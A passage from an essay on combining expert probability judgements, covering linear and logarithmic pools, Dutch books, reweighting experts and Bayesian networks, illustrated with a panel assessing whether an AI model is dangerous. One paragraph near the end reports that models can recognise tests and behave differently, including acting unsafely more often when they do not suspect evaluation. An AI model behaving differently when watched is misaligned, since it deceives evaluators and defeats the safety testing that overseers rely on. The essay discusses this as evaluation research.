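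| 100 | 93.9% | 74.0% | 94.8% | 20.8 |
| 1,000 | 96.5% | 95.4% | 99.5% | 4.1 |

Whether you pool or update first matters most when the evidence is strong enough to convince B but not A. Weak evidence changes the weights too little to matter much. Very strong evidence changes them a lot, but it also brings both posteriors close to 100%, so it hardly matters whose posterior gets more weight.

If the experts have different likelihoods, evidence that raises B's probability for H can still produce a negative gap. Suppose an expert C replaces A. Like A, C gives H a probability of 1%, but C thinks that 60% of models fail this test whether or not they are dangerous. After the failure, C stays at 1% and B moves to 79.4%, so update-then-pool gives 40.2%. If the analyst instead pools the experts' joint probabilities for H and the test result, and then updates on the failure, C's weight rises to 64%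 because C gave failure a higher probability than B did, and the result is 29.4%.

### When the two orders agree

For two experts, the covariance is a product of factors, so it is zero only if one expert has all the weight, both give E the same probability, or both have the same posterior. This is the two-person case of a theorem by Madansky, which Elkin and Pettigrew use to show that a linear pool can be externally Bayesian only if it copies one expert.

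The posteriors match if the experts have the same prior and likelihood, or if the evidence is decisive. If a harmless model could never fail the test, a failure would raise both A's and B's probabilities to 100%, and their weights would not matter.

With three or more experts, the differences can also cancel by coincidence. Suppose three equally weighted experts gave E probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%, and their posteriors are 50%, 20% and 50%. The pooled posterior is 40% in both orders, but a small change to almost any of these numbers would make the two results differ. This cancellation cannot happen with a yes/no hypothesis and a common likelihood, because the experts' posteriors then either consistently rise or consistently fall as their probabilities for E increase.

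Agreement on the probability of E is the most useful case because the analyst can check for it before the result is known. Experts who agree on the probability that the model will fail also agree on the probability that it will pass, so the order of pooling and updating will not matter with either result.

*Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) builds a general result on this condition. It defines the *common ground* as the propositions to which everyone gives the same non-zero probability. Learning is *fair* if the group learns only propositions from the common ground. Under fair learning, linear pooling gives the same answer whether the analyst pools before or after updating. Each expert's posterior is $P_i(H \text{ and } E)/P_i(E)$, and if the denominator is the same for everyone, the analyst can divide by it before or after averaging. The paper gives the proof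 with equal weights, but it works for any fixed weights that add up to one.

In one example, three people all give a 70% probability to the claim that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions. They give probabilities of 80%, 50% and 40% to the claim that the country needs new immigration policies. Once they learn that the first claim is true, these become 85.7%, 71.4% and 42.9%. Averaging them gives 66.7%, and so does pooling before the update. They then learn that current tax revenue is not enough to meet the cost of ageing, and both orders give 75%.

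The second step works because Gordienko and colleagues require the common ground to include combinations of its propositions. The three people agreed on the probability that tax revenue is sufficient, and also on the probability that tax revenue is sufficient and ageing is straining services. Had they not agreed on the combination, learning about ageing could have left them with different probabilities for tax revenue, and it could have mattered whether they pooled before or after updating on the next piece of evidence. A panel that expects a series of tests would therefore have to agree on the probability of each sequence of results, which is much harder than agreeing on each test separately.

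In the running example, an expert's probability of a failed test is 0.1 + 0.8 × $P_i(H)$. A and B could agree on that probability, as fair learning requires, only if they already agreed on H, and pooling their probabilities of H would then change nothing. Experts can satisfy fair learning and still disagree about H if they assign different likelihoods to the evidence, or if there are more than two hypotheses.

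For instance, suppose a model gives attackers no help, slight help or serious help, and its probability of failing the test is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 respectively. One expert gives the three hypotheses probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and another gives them 45%, 10% and 45%. Both therefore put the probability of failure at 50%. After a failure, their probabilities for serious help are 54% and 81%, and the equally weighted linear pool is 67.5% whether the experts' probabilities are pooled before or after updating.

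Yang proves a converse for a decision maker who relies on the experts' probabilities to choose between options, when there are at least four possible states of the world. He assumes that the decision maker ranks two options as the experts do whenever they all agree, and never values an option less when every expert comes to value it more. Under these conditions, only linear pools make the order of pooling and updating irrelevant whenever the experts agree on the probability of E. If the order must be irrelevant for all evidence, the decision maker can only copy one expert.

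This second result does not apply to logarithmic pools because they violate the first assumption. In Elkin and Pettigrew's weather example, both forecasters would value a bet on "no rain" the same as a bet on a fair coin, but under the logarithmic pool over three outcomes, the bet on the weather would be worth slightly more.

### Learning which expert is right

The new weights have a natural interpretation. Averaging is the correct way to combine probabilities when one of several cases applies and we don't know which, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show with an unobserved variable that selects the case. For a panel, each case is that a particular expert's probabilities are the right ones, and the weight $w_i$ is the probability that expert $i$ is the one. Bayes' rule then applies to this unknown as well:

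$$P(\text{expert } i \text{ is right} \mid E) = \frac{w_i P_i(E)}{\sum_j w_j P_j(E)}$$

Pooling first produces exactly these weights. Statisticians use the same calculation in *Bayesian model averaging*, which *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) describes as weighting each model's inferences by that model's posterior probability. On this interpretation, an analyst who updates first learns about H from the failed test but nothing about the experts.

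Betting leads to the same formula. Suppose A and B each have £50 and trade a contract that pays £1 if the model fails. Both are *Kelly bettors*, who bet to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. The contract trades at 22.4p, the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities. If the model fails, A ends up with £24.11 and B with £75.89, in the same proportions as the new weights. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) proves that such bettors always redistribute their wealth according to Bayes' rule.

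Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, find the same kind of shift in weights that do not measure credibility. They consider an agent that acts for two people with different goals and beliefs. In their example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20, while giving all of it to whoever turns out to be right has an expected value of 27 for each, so both prefer a robot that does the latter. The robot's priorities shift towards the person who predicted its observations better because that settles a bet both wanted to make. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the weights on their goals would stay fixed.

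Linear weights can also have other meanings. Romeijn, in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, represents linear pooling as a Bayesian update on other people's opinions. Under certain assumptions, the weights correspond to "truth-conduciveness", a quantity from work on Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns how reliably a majority vote finds the truth. Pettigrew's own argument for linear pooling doesn't require the weights to mean anything. An analyst who chose 50/50 weights only as a fair compromise has not claimed a 50% chance that A is right, and so needs another reason to update the weights as if they were probabilities.

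The model-averaging interpretation assumes that one expert's whole set of probabilities is right and the others' are wrong. Real experts often each know something the others do not. Tammet and colleagues distinguish reports that describe alternative cases from reports that provide evidence about the same case, and averaging is derived only for the first kind. If A knows more about the model and B knows more about attackers, there is no good answer to which of them is right, but the formula will still shift weight from one to the other.

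The new weights also depend only on how well the experts predicted the evidence compared with each other. Yang compares two panels of two experts. Both experts on the first panel gave an outbreak a probability of only 10%, while both on the second were certain it would happen. The two panels have the same posteriors about its severity. The weights don't change in either panel after the outbreak, so the pooled posteriors are identical. But a decision maker might reasonably trust the first panel less because it gave the outbreak such a low probability.

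An expert can also gain weight by luck. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a naive Bayesian who believes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time when neither is true, and points out that this person would be strongly convinced that one of the two was better. Suppose the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds of the 80% hypothesis against the 20% hypothesis by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 100 tosses, there is more than a one-in-three chance that heads or tails leads by at least ten, and a lead of ten gives odds of about a million to one between two hypotheses that are equally wrong. More tosses make this worse, because the typical lead grows.

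Similar problems occur with real statistical models. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) shows that the method can assign nearly all the probability to one model on one dataset and to a different model on a slightly different dataset.

Even one result can change the weights a lot. Pettigrew discusses an objection from the philosopher Julia Staffel about two polling experts, Nate and Ann, who have been equally accurate throughout their careers and so have equal weights. Ann gives an event a probability of 80%, Nate gives it 20%, and it happens. Ann's weight rises to 80% and Nate's falls to 20%, as if they had no track records.

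Pettigrew replies that one later result can reverse the shift, and that beliefs about a trick coin behave the same way. If we know that the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and we see 500 heads and 500 tails, both hypotheses are equally probable. One more head then raises the probability of the 80% hypothesis from 50% to 80%. The comparison is mathematically exact, but it assumes we know that one of the two hypotheses is true. In practice, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is about 24 standard deviations from what either hypothesis predicts, so we should doubt both. Nate and Ann's equal records likewise suggest that neither of them is simply right.

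Finally, an expert can predict the evidence well and still be wrong about the hypothesis. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) predicted short-term events and long-term risks. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The domain experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. If an analyst had given the two groups equal weights at the start and treated each group's figure as one expert's opinion, this result alone would have moved the weights to 79% for the domain experts and 21% for the superforecasters.

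The domain experts also gave higher probabilities to the scores that AI reached on three other benchmarks. If each group had considered the four outcomes independent, including those results would raise the domain experts' weight to more than 98%, and the analyst's pooled estimate of a long-term risk from AI would come almost entirely from them. The groups probably did not consider the outcomes independent, since fast AI progress makes all four more likely, but the domain experts' weight would still rise.

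The tournament gives little support for such a large shift. Across the 38 questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their forecasts of long-term risks. Those questions cover several subjects, so they do not directly test whether accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks predicts good judgement about AI risk. But the comparison between the groups can depend heavily on which questions are used as evidence. Both groups were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, but the superforecasters' median forecasts were closer to the truth on both.

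## Whether the order ought to matter

Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that a failed test would put the probability of H at 62.3%. The model fails the test on Tuesday, and the forecaster gives H only 43.9%. We would suspect a mistake, since the failed test is the only thing that happened in between. A panel that averages its members' opinions with fixed weights does this in the running example, although A and B have each followed Bayes' rule. Some authors conclude that panels should not average. Others reply that the weights should change, or that a panel need not behave like one person.

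### A certain loss

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that each look fair to the bettor but together lose money whatever happens. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) argue that any group that bets on its pooled probabilities but doesn't update them by Bayes' rule is vulnerable to a Dutch book.

In the running example, a bookmaker sells the panel a conditional bet on H for 62.3p before the test. The bet pays £1 if the model fails and H is true, and the bookmaker refunds the price if the model passes. The panel considers this price fair because its pooled prior gives H a probability of 62.3% conditional on a failure. The bookmaker also sells the panel a side bet that pays 18.4p if the model fails. The panel puts the chance of a failure at 22.4%, so it pays 4.1p.

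If the model fails, A and B update, and the panel averages their new opinions using the old weights. It is then willing to sell a £1 bet on H for 43.9p, and the bookmaker buys one.

| | Model fails, H true | Model fails, H false | Model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet, bought for 62.3p | +37.7p | −62.3p | 0 |
| Side bet, bought for 4.1p | +14.3p | +14.3p | −4.1p |
| Bet on H, sold for 43.9p | −56.1p | +43.9p | no bet |
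| Total | −4.1p | −4.1p | −4.1p |

The loss is the 18.4p gap times the 22.4% chance of a failure, and this product is the covariance calculated earlier. If the gap had the opposite sign, the bookmaker would take the other side of each bet. Neither A nor B would lose money this way when betting alone. In Russell and colleagues' version, a company board loses $1,000 to a stockbroker. The board's policy would commit it to the same bets even if she explained the whole scheme in advance.

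Risk panels seldom deal with bookmakers, but the same inconsistency can upset a plan. Suppose a developer will withhold the model if the panel's probability for H exceeds 50%. Before the test, the pooled prior implies that a failure would block the release, so the developer prepares for a delay. The model then fails. The panel has learned nothing else, but the average of its members' updated probabilities is 43.9%, so the release goes ahead.

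### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asks which rules would let a group act like a single rational person over time. At any moment, the group must choose as if it were maximizing expected utility. When everyone learns that an event has occurred, the group must update its preferences by Bayes' rule. He adds two mild conditions. Small changes in the members' preferences must not cause abrupt changes in the group's, and if the members agree on every probability and are all indifferent between two options, the group must be indifferent too.

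He proves that only one family of rules meets all these conditions. In that family, the group's utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a logarithmic pool with weights that add up to one. The weights on the members' beliefs may depend on what the members value, but not on what they believe.

The theorem does not cover a list of only two states. If the states are just H and not H, the group can only learn which one is true, and that leaves nothing to pool. The running example therefore needs four states, each combining H or not H with a pass or a failure. On that list, the logarithmic pool gives 37.2% whether the experts pool before or after updating.

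### Letting the weights change

The Dutch book works only if the panel goes back to equal weights after the test. If the panel uses the new weights that pooling first implies, with 75.9% for B, its price for a bet on H stays at 62.3p and the bookmaker cannot buy one for less. So the Dutch book is an argument against averaging again with the original weights, and a linear pool can avoid it by updating them.

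This is compatible with Dietrich's theorem because his rules use only the members' current opinions, which are 8.3% and 79.4% after the failure. The new weights depend on the 10.8% and 34% that A and B had given to a failure, and nobody can work these out from the posteriors alone. Dietrich notes that letting linear weights depend on current opinions does not help, unless one member gets all the weight. A panel that reweights therefore needs a record of its members' predictions, such as their original answers, and not just their latest answers.

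A policy can also avoid a Dutch book and still be a poor one. Russell and colleagues describe a group that picks a set of prior probabilities at the outset, updates them only on what all its members are certain of, and ignores everything else they think. No bookmaker could exploit this group by timing bets around new evidence, but the group would have little reason to consult experts. The Dutch book argument can rule out some policies, but choosing among the rest depends on other considerations, including whether one test result is enough evidence about A and B to justify changing their weights so much.

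### What the revised opinions leave out

Yang argues that a decision maker can reasonably reach different answers depending on whether they pool before or after updating. In his outbreak example, someone who sees only Alice's and Bob's revised opinions cannot tell that the outbreak surprised Alice but not Bob. Someone who starts from their priors can tell, and may trust Alice less as a result. Yang therefore does not consider it a flaw that the linear pool gives different answers in the two orders.

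He allows that it matters whom the pool is for. If it represents Alice and Bob in a decision they share, cutting Alice's influence because of one bad prediction may be unfair. A decision maker choosing for herself has no duty to preserve Alice's influence, and an analyst filling in a risk model is normally in that position.

In another of his thought experiments, a patient consults two experts about whether she is healthy. They run a test with two possible results, which both experts consider equally likely. Here is how probable each expert would consider it that she is healthy:

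| | After result *g* | After result *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 90% | 50% |
| Bob | 80% | 0% |

The result is *g*. If the patient knows the whole table, she can see that both experts regard *g* as good news. If she hears only "90%" and "80%", she cannot rule out that Alice would have said 90% whatever the result, which would make Alice's answer less informative. Both experts may even have taken *g* as bad news and been more optimistic before. A cautious patient might then act on a lower figure than she would have with the full table. A simple average is 85% in both orders, so this example challenges averaging itself as well as the demand for a single answer.

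In both examples, the decision maker has lost some of the experts' earlier answers. An analyst who still has them can take Alice's surprise into account before or after pooling. The examples therefore give a good reason to keep the original answers, but a weaker reason to accept that the order of pooling and updating should change the result when all the answers are available.

### How far to respect agreement

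Yang's result is that the decision maker must copy one expert if the order is never to matter, whereas Dietrich's theorem allows logarithmic pools that give every expert some weight. Both can hold because they require the pool to respect different kinds of agreement. Yang's decision maker must prefer one option to another whenever every expert's probabilities favour it. Dietrich's group has to follow its members only when they all assign the same probability to every event.

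The company board from the Dutch book example shows the difference. Half the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance. The other half reverses these probabilities, and everyone considers the two outcomes independent. The stockbroker's first bet costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both halves put the chance of that at 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, so every member expects a profit of about $560.

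| | First half | Second half | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/4 |
| Only anvils succeed | 4/9 | 1/9 | 5/18 | 1/4 |
| Only balloons succeed | 1/9 | 4/9 | 5/18 | 1/4 |
| Both fail | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/4 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 5/9 | 5/9 | 5/9 | 1/2 |

With the logarithmic pool, the board expects to lose $1,500 on a bet that every member wants to take, so it turns the bet down. Yang's condition forbids this, but Dietrich's allows it because the members disagree about the factories.

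If one half of the board is right about both factories, the chance is 5/9 whichever half it is, and the board should take the bet. But each half may be too optimistic about one factory and too pessimistic about the other. If both factories have an even chance, the board should refuse the bet, as it would using the logarithmic pool.

Dietrich calls an agreement *spurious* if it rests on conflicting beliefs. In a story he adapts from other economists, two gentlemen both want to fight a duel because each is 85% sure of winning. They agree to fight, but at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances. Yang accepts that such disagreement can undermine a consensus. If some experts are certain of one state of the world and the rest are certain of another, they will all consider a bet that pays in both states safe. A decision maker might still decline the bet, since such confident disagreement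 is a reason to doubt the whole panel.

No cleverer pooling rule could satisfy everyone here. Russell and colleagues show this with two experts and three outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Expert 2 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

Suppose one expert gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and another gives them 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. A pooling rule that treats both experts alike and all outcomes alike, and keeps any probability on which the experts agree, must give outcome 3 a probability of 2/7 and outcomes 1 and 2 a probability of 5/14 each. If both experts then learn that outcome 1 did not happen, their probabilities for outcomes 2 and 3 become 2/3 and 1/3 for the first expert, and 1/3 and 2/3 for the second. By the same symmetry, pooling these gives each outcome 1/2, but updating the pooled prior gives 5/9 and 4/9.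 The order therefore matters for every rule of this kind.

Yang avoids the problem by using the weaker requirement described earlier, that the two orders must give the same answer only when the experts gave the evidence E the same probability. His proof that this leads to linear pooling uses the fact that if an expert gives E a probability of 40%, their prior is a mixture of 40% their posterior given E and 60% their posterior given not E. If all the experts say 40%, the pooled prior must combine the pooled posteriors in the same proportions. A rule that does so for every such mixture must be a weighted average.

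The board's logarithmic pool also depends on how the analyst divides the outcomes. If the board pools only the probability that exactly one factory will succeed, it gets 5/9, but if it pools the probabilities of the four combinations, it gets 1/2. Dietrich replies that linear pools are not stable in practice either, because people's probabilities tend to shift when they are given a more detailed list of outcomes. That weakens the case for linear pools but does not remove the extra instability that logarithmic pooling adds.

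### Learning the weights of a logarithmic pool

The statistician Dennis Lindley objected that fixed weights don't reflect how well each expert forecast the data. In the running example, a logarithmic pool with equal weights would still weight A and B equally after any number of tests, even if B had predicted the results much better.

The obvious remedy is to learn the weights from the data. In *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023) start with a probability distribution over the possible weights and update it along with everything else. Each choice of weights gives a pooled prior, and the weights whose pooled priors gave the data a higher probability become more probable.

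This makes the order matter again. Suppose the analyst thinks that the right weight for B is either 1/4 or 3/4, with equal probability:

| B's weight | Pooled prior for H | Probability of a failed test | Pooled posterior for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.5% | 12.0% | 18.8% |
| 3/4 | 14.4% | 21.5% | 60.2% |

If the analyst pools first, the failed test raises the probability that B's weight should be 3/4 from 50% to 64.2%. Averaging the two pooled posteriors with these new probabilities gives 45.4%. If the experts update first and the analyst then pools their posteriors, with the two weights still equally probable, the result is 39.5%. The order makes no difference for any one choice of weights, but averaging over several choices is a linear pool of logarithmic pools, so the order affects the result, as it does with other linear pools.

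How much the order matters depends on how fast the weights change. Carvalho and colleagues reanalyse a case in which four experts estimated the chance that a device would survive, with averages of 95%, 80%, 90% and 70%. Nine out of ten devices then survived. The average weights, which had started at 25% each, became 26%, 24%, 27% and 23%. With a shift this small, the two orders would give nearly the same result. Carvalho and colleagues also ran simulations, in which the weights remained quite uncertain even with very large samples.

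Learning the weights can still help when one source fits poorly. In 1978, influenza infected 512 of the 763 boys at an English boarding school. Carvalho and colleagues estimated how many people each case would infect in a population with no immunity, by pooling a vague prior with one based on earlier outbreaks. The earlier outbreaks suggested about 1.5, but the school's outbreak spread unusually fast. The learned weight on the vague prior averaged 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.99. Fixing the weights at one half gave the lowest estimates of transmission and too few cases.

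If an analyst wants the weights to reflect forecasting success, pooling before updating can give a different result from pooling after, even with a logarithmic pool. The consistent choice is to set the starting distribution over the weights once, before the evidence arrives, and then update it.

### Treating the experts' answers as data

Another approach uses no pooling formula. A *supra-Bayesian* analyst starts with a prior and treats the experts' answers as evidence, like instrument readings. Suppose the analyst's prior for H is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Based on earlier panels, the analyst thinks answers of 1% and 30% are half as likely if H is true as if it is false. The failed test has its usual likelihood ratio of 9, and we assume it is independent of the answers, given whether H is true. The final odds are 1/9 × 1/2 × 9 = 1/2, a probability of 33.3%. The analyst gets the same result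 whether they update on the answers or the test first.

The hard part is justifying the 1/2. The analyst needs to know how often experts like A and B give such answers when H is true and when it is false, and how correlated their errors are. Few panels on rare risks have a track record long enough to show this.

Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, identify a case where a logarithmic pool gives the supra-Bayesian answer without any of this work. All the experts start from the same prior, which gives every possibility a nonzero probability. Each then privately learns something true that rules out some of the possibilities. Everyone knows what each expert might have learned, and the experts report their full distributions.

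For example, suppose a server has crashed and there are four equally probable causes. One engineer's logs rule out the first cause, and another's rule out the second:

| | Cause 1 | Cause 2 | Cause 3 | Cause 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Engineer 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Linear pool | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Someone who had read both sets of logs would agree with the logarithmic pool. The linear pool still gives a third of the probability to causes that one of the engineers knows to be impossible. Baccelli and Stewart prove that under these assumptions, the logarithmic pool matches the supra-Bayesian answer for any nonzero weights that add up to one. The linear pool matches only if all the experts have learned the same thing.

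This result depends entirely on the zeros, and the running example has none. If A and B had started from the same prior for H and had learned only facts that rule out H or its negation, each would now give H either that prior, 0% or 100%, so they could not be at 1% and 30%. The result might still apply to a much longer list of possibilities, but A and B would then have to report a probability for each one.

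Experts who agree on a probability can still update it differently on the same evidence. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, imagine that Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin, while Beatrice has seen 3 heads in 10. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 30%, so any average of the two is also 30%. Suppose they then watch ten more tosses together, all heads. If each simply uses the proportion of heads seen so far, Ahmed moves to 40/110, or 36%, and Beatrice to 13/20, or 65%. The average of their new probabilities is 51%, but together they have seen 43 heads in 120 tosses, which is 36%.

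Babic and colleagues therefore recommend combining the evidence behind the opinions, after removing any overlap. The ten shared tosses then count once, and it makes no difference whether Ahmed and Beatrice merge their records before or after adding those tosses. This works well if the experts can list their evidence and identify what they share. For a rare event, much of an expert's opinion may come from analogy and general experience, which are difficult to list.

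### Keeping the whole range

The analyst can also decline to choose a single set of weights. Stewart and Ojea Quintana propose keeping every possible weighted average of the experts' distributions. In the running example, the panel's probability for H is then the range from 1% to 30%. After the failed test, it is the range from 8.3% to 79.4%, whether the analyst updates every average of the experts' priors or takes every average of their posteriors.

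The order makes no difference to the complete set of averages because updating an average only changes its weights. An average that gave B half the weight gives B 75.9% after updating, and a different average now gives B half. B's new weight still takes every value from zero to one as its original weight does, so the set stays the same.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana argue that a set is also a more honest consensus, since a single pooled figure may match no member's belief. But the range may be too wide to settle a decision. If the developer withholds a model whenever H is more probable than 5%, the whole range is above the limit and the decision is clear. If the limit is 50%, the range extends to both sides of it and the decision remains open.

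The order matters again if the analyst considers only weights for B between 1/4 and 3/4. Updating first then gives a range from 26.1% to 61.6%, while pooling first gives one from 44.7% to 72.6%. Yang studies rules of this kind, in which a cautious decision maker judges each option by the least favourable weights in a given set. Under these rules, the order can matter even when the experts agree on the probability of the evidence.

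### When the world has changed

All these proposals keep Bayes' rule. In *Imaging all the People*, Leitgeb instead keeps the linear pool with its fixed weights and replaces Bayes' rule with *imaging*. Under Bayes' rule, a person drops the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Under imaging, the person moves the probability of each excluded possibility to the one it would have turned into, or divides it among several. Everyone moves it in the same proportions, whatever probabilities they started with.

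Leitgeb's example is a fruit basket that contains an apple and a banana, only a pear, or only an apple. One person gives the three cases probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and another gives each case 1/3. Their average probability that there is an apple is 1/2. They then hear that there is no banana.

If the news means that there never was a banana, the experts should use Bayes' rule, and the linear pool's result depends on the order. The probability of an apple is 35% if they update first and 33.3% if they pool first. But the news may mean that someone has taken any banana that was there. In that case, a basket that held an apple and a banana now holds only an apple, so all the probability of the first basket moves to the second. The probability of an apple stays at 1/2 in both orders, as it should, since taking a banana does not affect the apple.

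Leitgeb draws on a theorem that Peter Gärdenfors proved in 1982. It implies that imaging is the only way of updating that gives the same answer before and after linear pooling for every choice of weights. But imaging is suitable only for news that something has changed. In the running example, the failed test is news about a model that has stayed the same, so imaging is not a suitable way to make the order irrelevant for linear pooling.

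The order doesn't affect linear pooling for interventions, which risk models also have to include. Suppose that instead of testing the model, the developer retrains it. A and B agree that this makes a dangerous model harmless four times out of five, and leaves a harmless one harmless. Their probabilities for H fall from 1% and 30% to 0.2% and 6%. The linear pool is 3.1% in both orders. Stewart and Ojea Quintana point out that logarithmic pools lack this property. Here the logarithmic pool gives 1.23% if the analyst pools before accounting for the retraining, and 1.12% if afterwards. Keeping all the weighted averages, instead of choosing one, gives a range of 0.2% to 6% in either order.

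## Evidence that experts read differently

In the running example, A and B agree that a failed test is nine times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless. When experts disagree about this ratio, they have no common likelihood, and external Bayesianity no longer guarantees that pooling before updating gives the same result as pooling after.

Experts have several reasons to disagree about AI evaluations. If the questions leaked into the training data, a harmless model may answer them from memory and appear to have dangerous knowledge. If the testers made little effort to draw out the model's abilities, a dangerous model may appear safe. Outsiders often cannot check for these problems. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) recounts that no developer's report met a standard set of reporting criteria for chemical and biological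 tests. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently than it would in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models can often tell when they are being tested. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research concluded for this reason that its tests of Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of alignment. Researchers disagree about how much this recognition matters. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that one model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but that suspicion did not seem to change outcomes systematically. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies that conflict in the same way.

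Suppose B suspects a leak. B still expects a dangerous model to fail with probability 0.9, but now thinks a harmless one would fail with probability 0.6. B's likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, while A's is still 9. After the failure, A moves from 1% to 8.3% as before, but B moves from 30% to only 39.1%.

### Averaging the readings

If the experts update first, the logarithmic pool of their posteriors, 8.3% and 39.1%, is 19.5%. If the analyst pools first, the pooled prior is 6.2%, and the analyst has to decide how to read the test. A's likelihood ratio would raise the pooled prior to 37.2%, and B's would raise it to 9.0%.

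The reading that matches update-then-pool is the weighted geometric mean of the experts' likelihoods. Write $L_i(h)$ for the probability that expert $i$ gives the evidence under hypothesis $h$. Each posterior is proportional to $L_i(h)\,P_i(h)$, so the logarithmic pool of the posteriors is

$$P(h) \propto \prod_i \bigl(L_i(h)\,P_i(h)\bigr)^{w_i} = \prod_i L_i(h)^{w_i} \times \prod_i P_i(h)^{w_i}$$

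The last product is the pooled prior before rescaling, and the product before it acts as a single likelihood for the whole panel. Here that likelihood is 0.9 if H is true and √(0.1 × 0.6), or 0.245, if H is false. The likelihood ratio is 3.67, which raises the pooled probability of H from 6.2% to 19.5%.

In log-odds, the failure is worth 2.20 to A and 0.41 to B. The average is 1.30, the logarithm of 3.67.

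Koliander and colleagues introduce a property called *generalized Bayesianity*. A pooling rule has it if the analyst can combine the experts' likelihoods into one without looking at their priors, and if updating the pooled prior on that likelihood gives the same answer as pooling the posteriors. Logarithmic pools have this property, but linear pools have it only if they give one expert all the weight.

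In the running example, the linear pool of A's and B's posteriors is 23.7%. Reaching it from their average prior of 15.5% requires a likelihood ratio of 1.7. If A and B swap priors but keep their readings of the test, the average prior is still 15.5%, but the average posterior becomes 40.5%, which requires a ratio of 3.7. No single combined reading of the test therefore gives the linear pool's posterior in both cases. With the logarithmic pool, the required ratio is 3.67 in both cases.

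The geometric mean is a compromise and may not be the best estimate of how the test behaves. It also gives each expert's reading of the test the same weight as that expert's prior for H, which is awkward if A specializes in evaluations and B in how attackers work.

### Pooling the whole table

The analyst can avoid choosing a combined likelihood by pooling the experts' probabilities for every combination of H and the test result. A and B then need to say in advance how likely each combination is:

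| | A | B | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, test failed | 0.9% | 27% | 6.5% |
| H true, test passed | 0.1% | 3% | 0.7% |
| H false, test failed | 9.9% | 42% | 26.9% |
| H false, test passed | 89.1% | 28% | 65.9% |

When the model fails, the analyst deletes the two "passed" rows and rescales the others. The probability of H is then 6.5 / (6.5 + 26.9), or 19.5%, the same as when the experts update first.

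Pooling before or after updating gives the same result because A and B's disagreement about the test is now part of their priors. Both accept that a failure rules out the "passed" rows, so they share a likelihood again.

Even with the test result on the list, the linear pool's result depends on whether pooling or updating comes first. It gives 35.0% if the analyst pools the whole table and then updates, and 23.7% if the experts update first.

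Even with a logarithmic pool, the longer list has a drawback: it changes the probability of H before anyone runs the test. The pooled table gives H a probability of 7.2%, while pooling H alone gives 6.2%. A and B agree about how a dangerous model would do on the test but disagree about how a harmless one would. Logarithmic pooling gives relatively more weight to entries on which the experts are close together, so their disagreement about harmless models raises the pooled probability of H.

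One percentage point may not matter, but the effect grows with the number of tests. Suppose the analyst lists ten such tests, and both experts consider the results independent once they know whether H is true. The pooled probability of H rises to 26.2% before anyone has run a test, even though nothing about the model has changed. An analyst who pools whole tables should therefore leave out tests that nobody expects to run.

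### Pooling one node at a time

Whole tables are impractical for large risk models, since twenty yes/no questions have more than a million combinations of answers. A *Bayesian network* reduces the work by drawing each question as a node, with arrows from its *parents*, the nodes that directly influence it. For each node, the experts give probabilities only for each combination of its parents' values. If no node has more than two parents, twenty yes/no nodes need at most 80 probabilities from each expert.

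The natural way to pool such networks is to agree on the arrows and then pool each node's probabilities separately. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) describes this two-stage method for networks of causes and effects. In the running example, there are two nodes, with an arrow from H to the test result. The analyst has to pool three numbers:

| | A | B | Logarithmic pool |
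|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 1% | 30% | 6.2% |
| Test fails if H is true | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Test fails if H is false | 10% | 60% | 29.0% |

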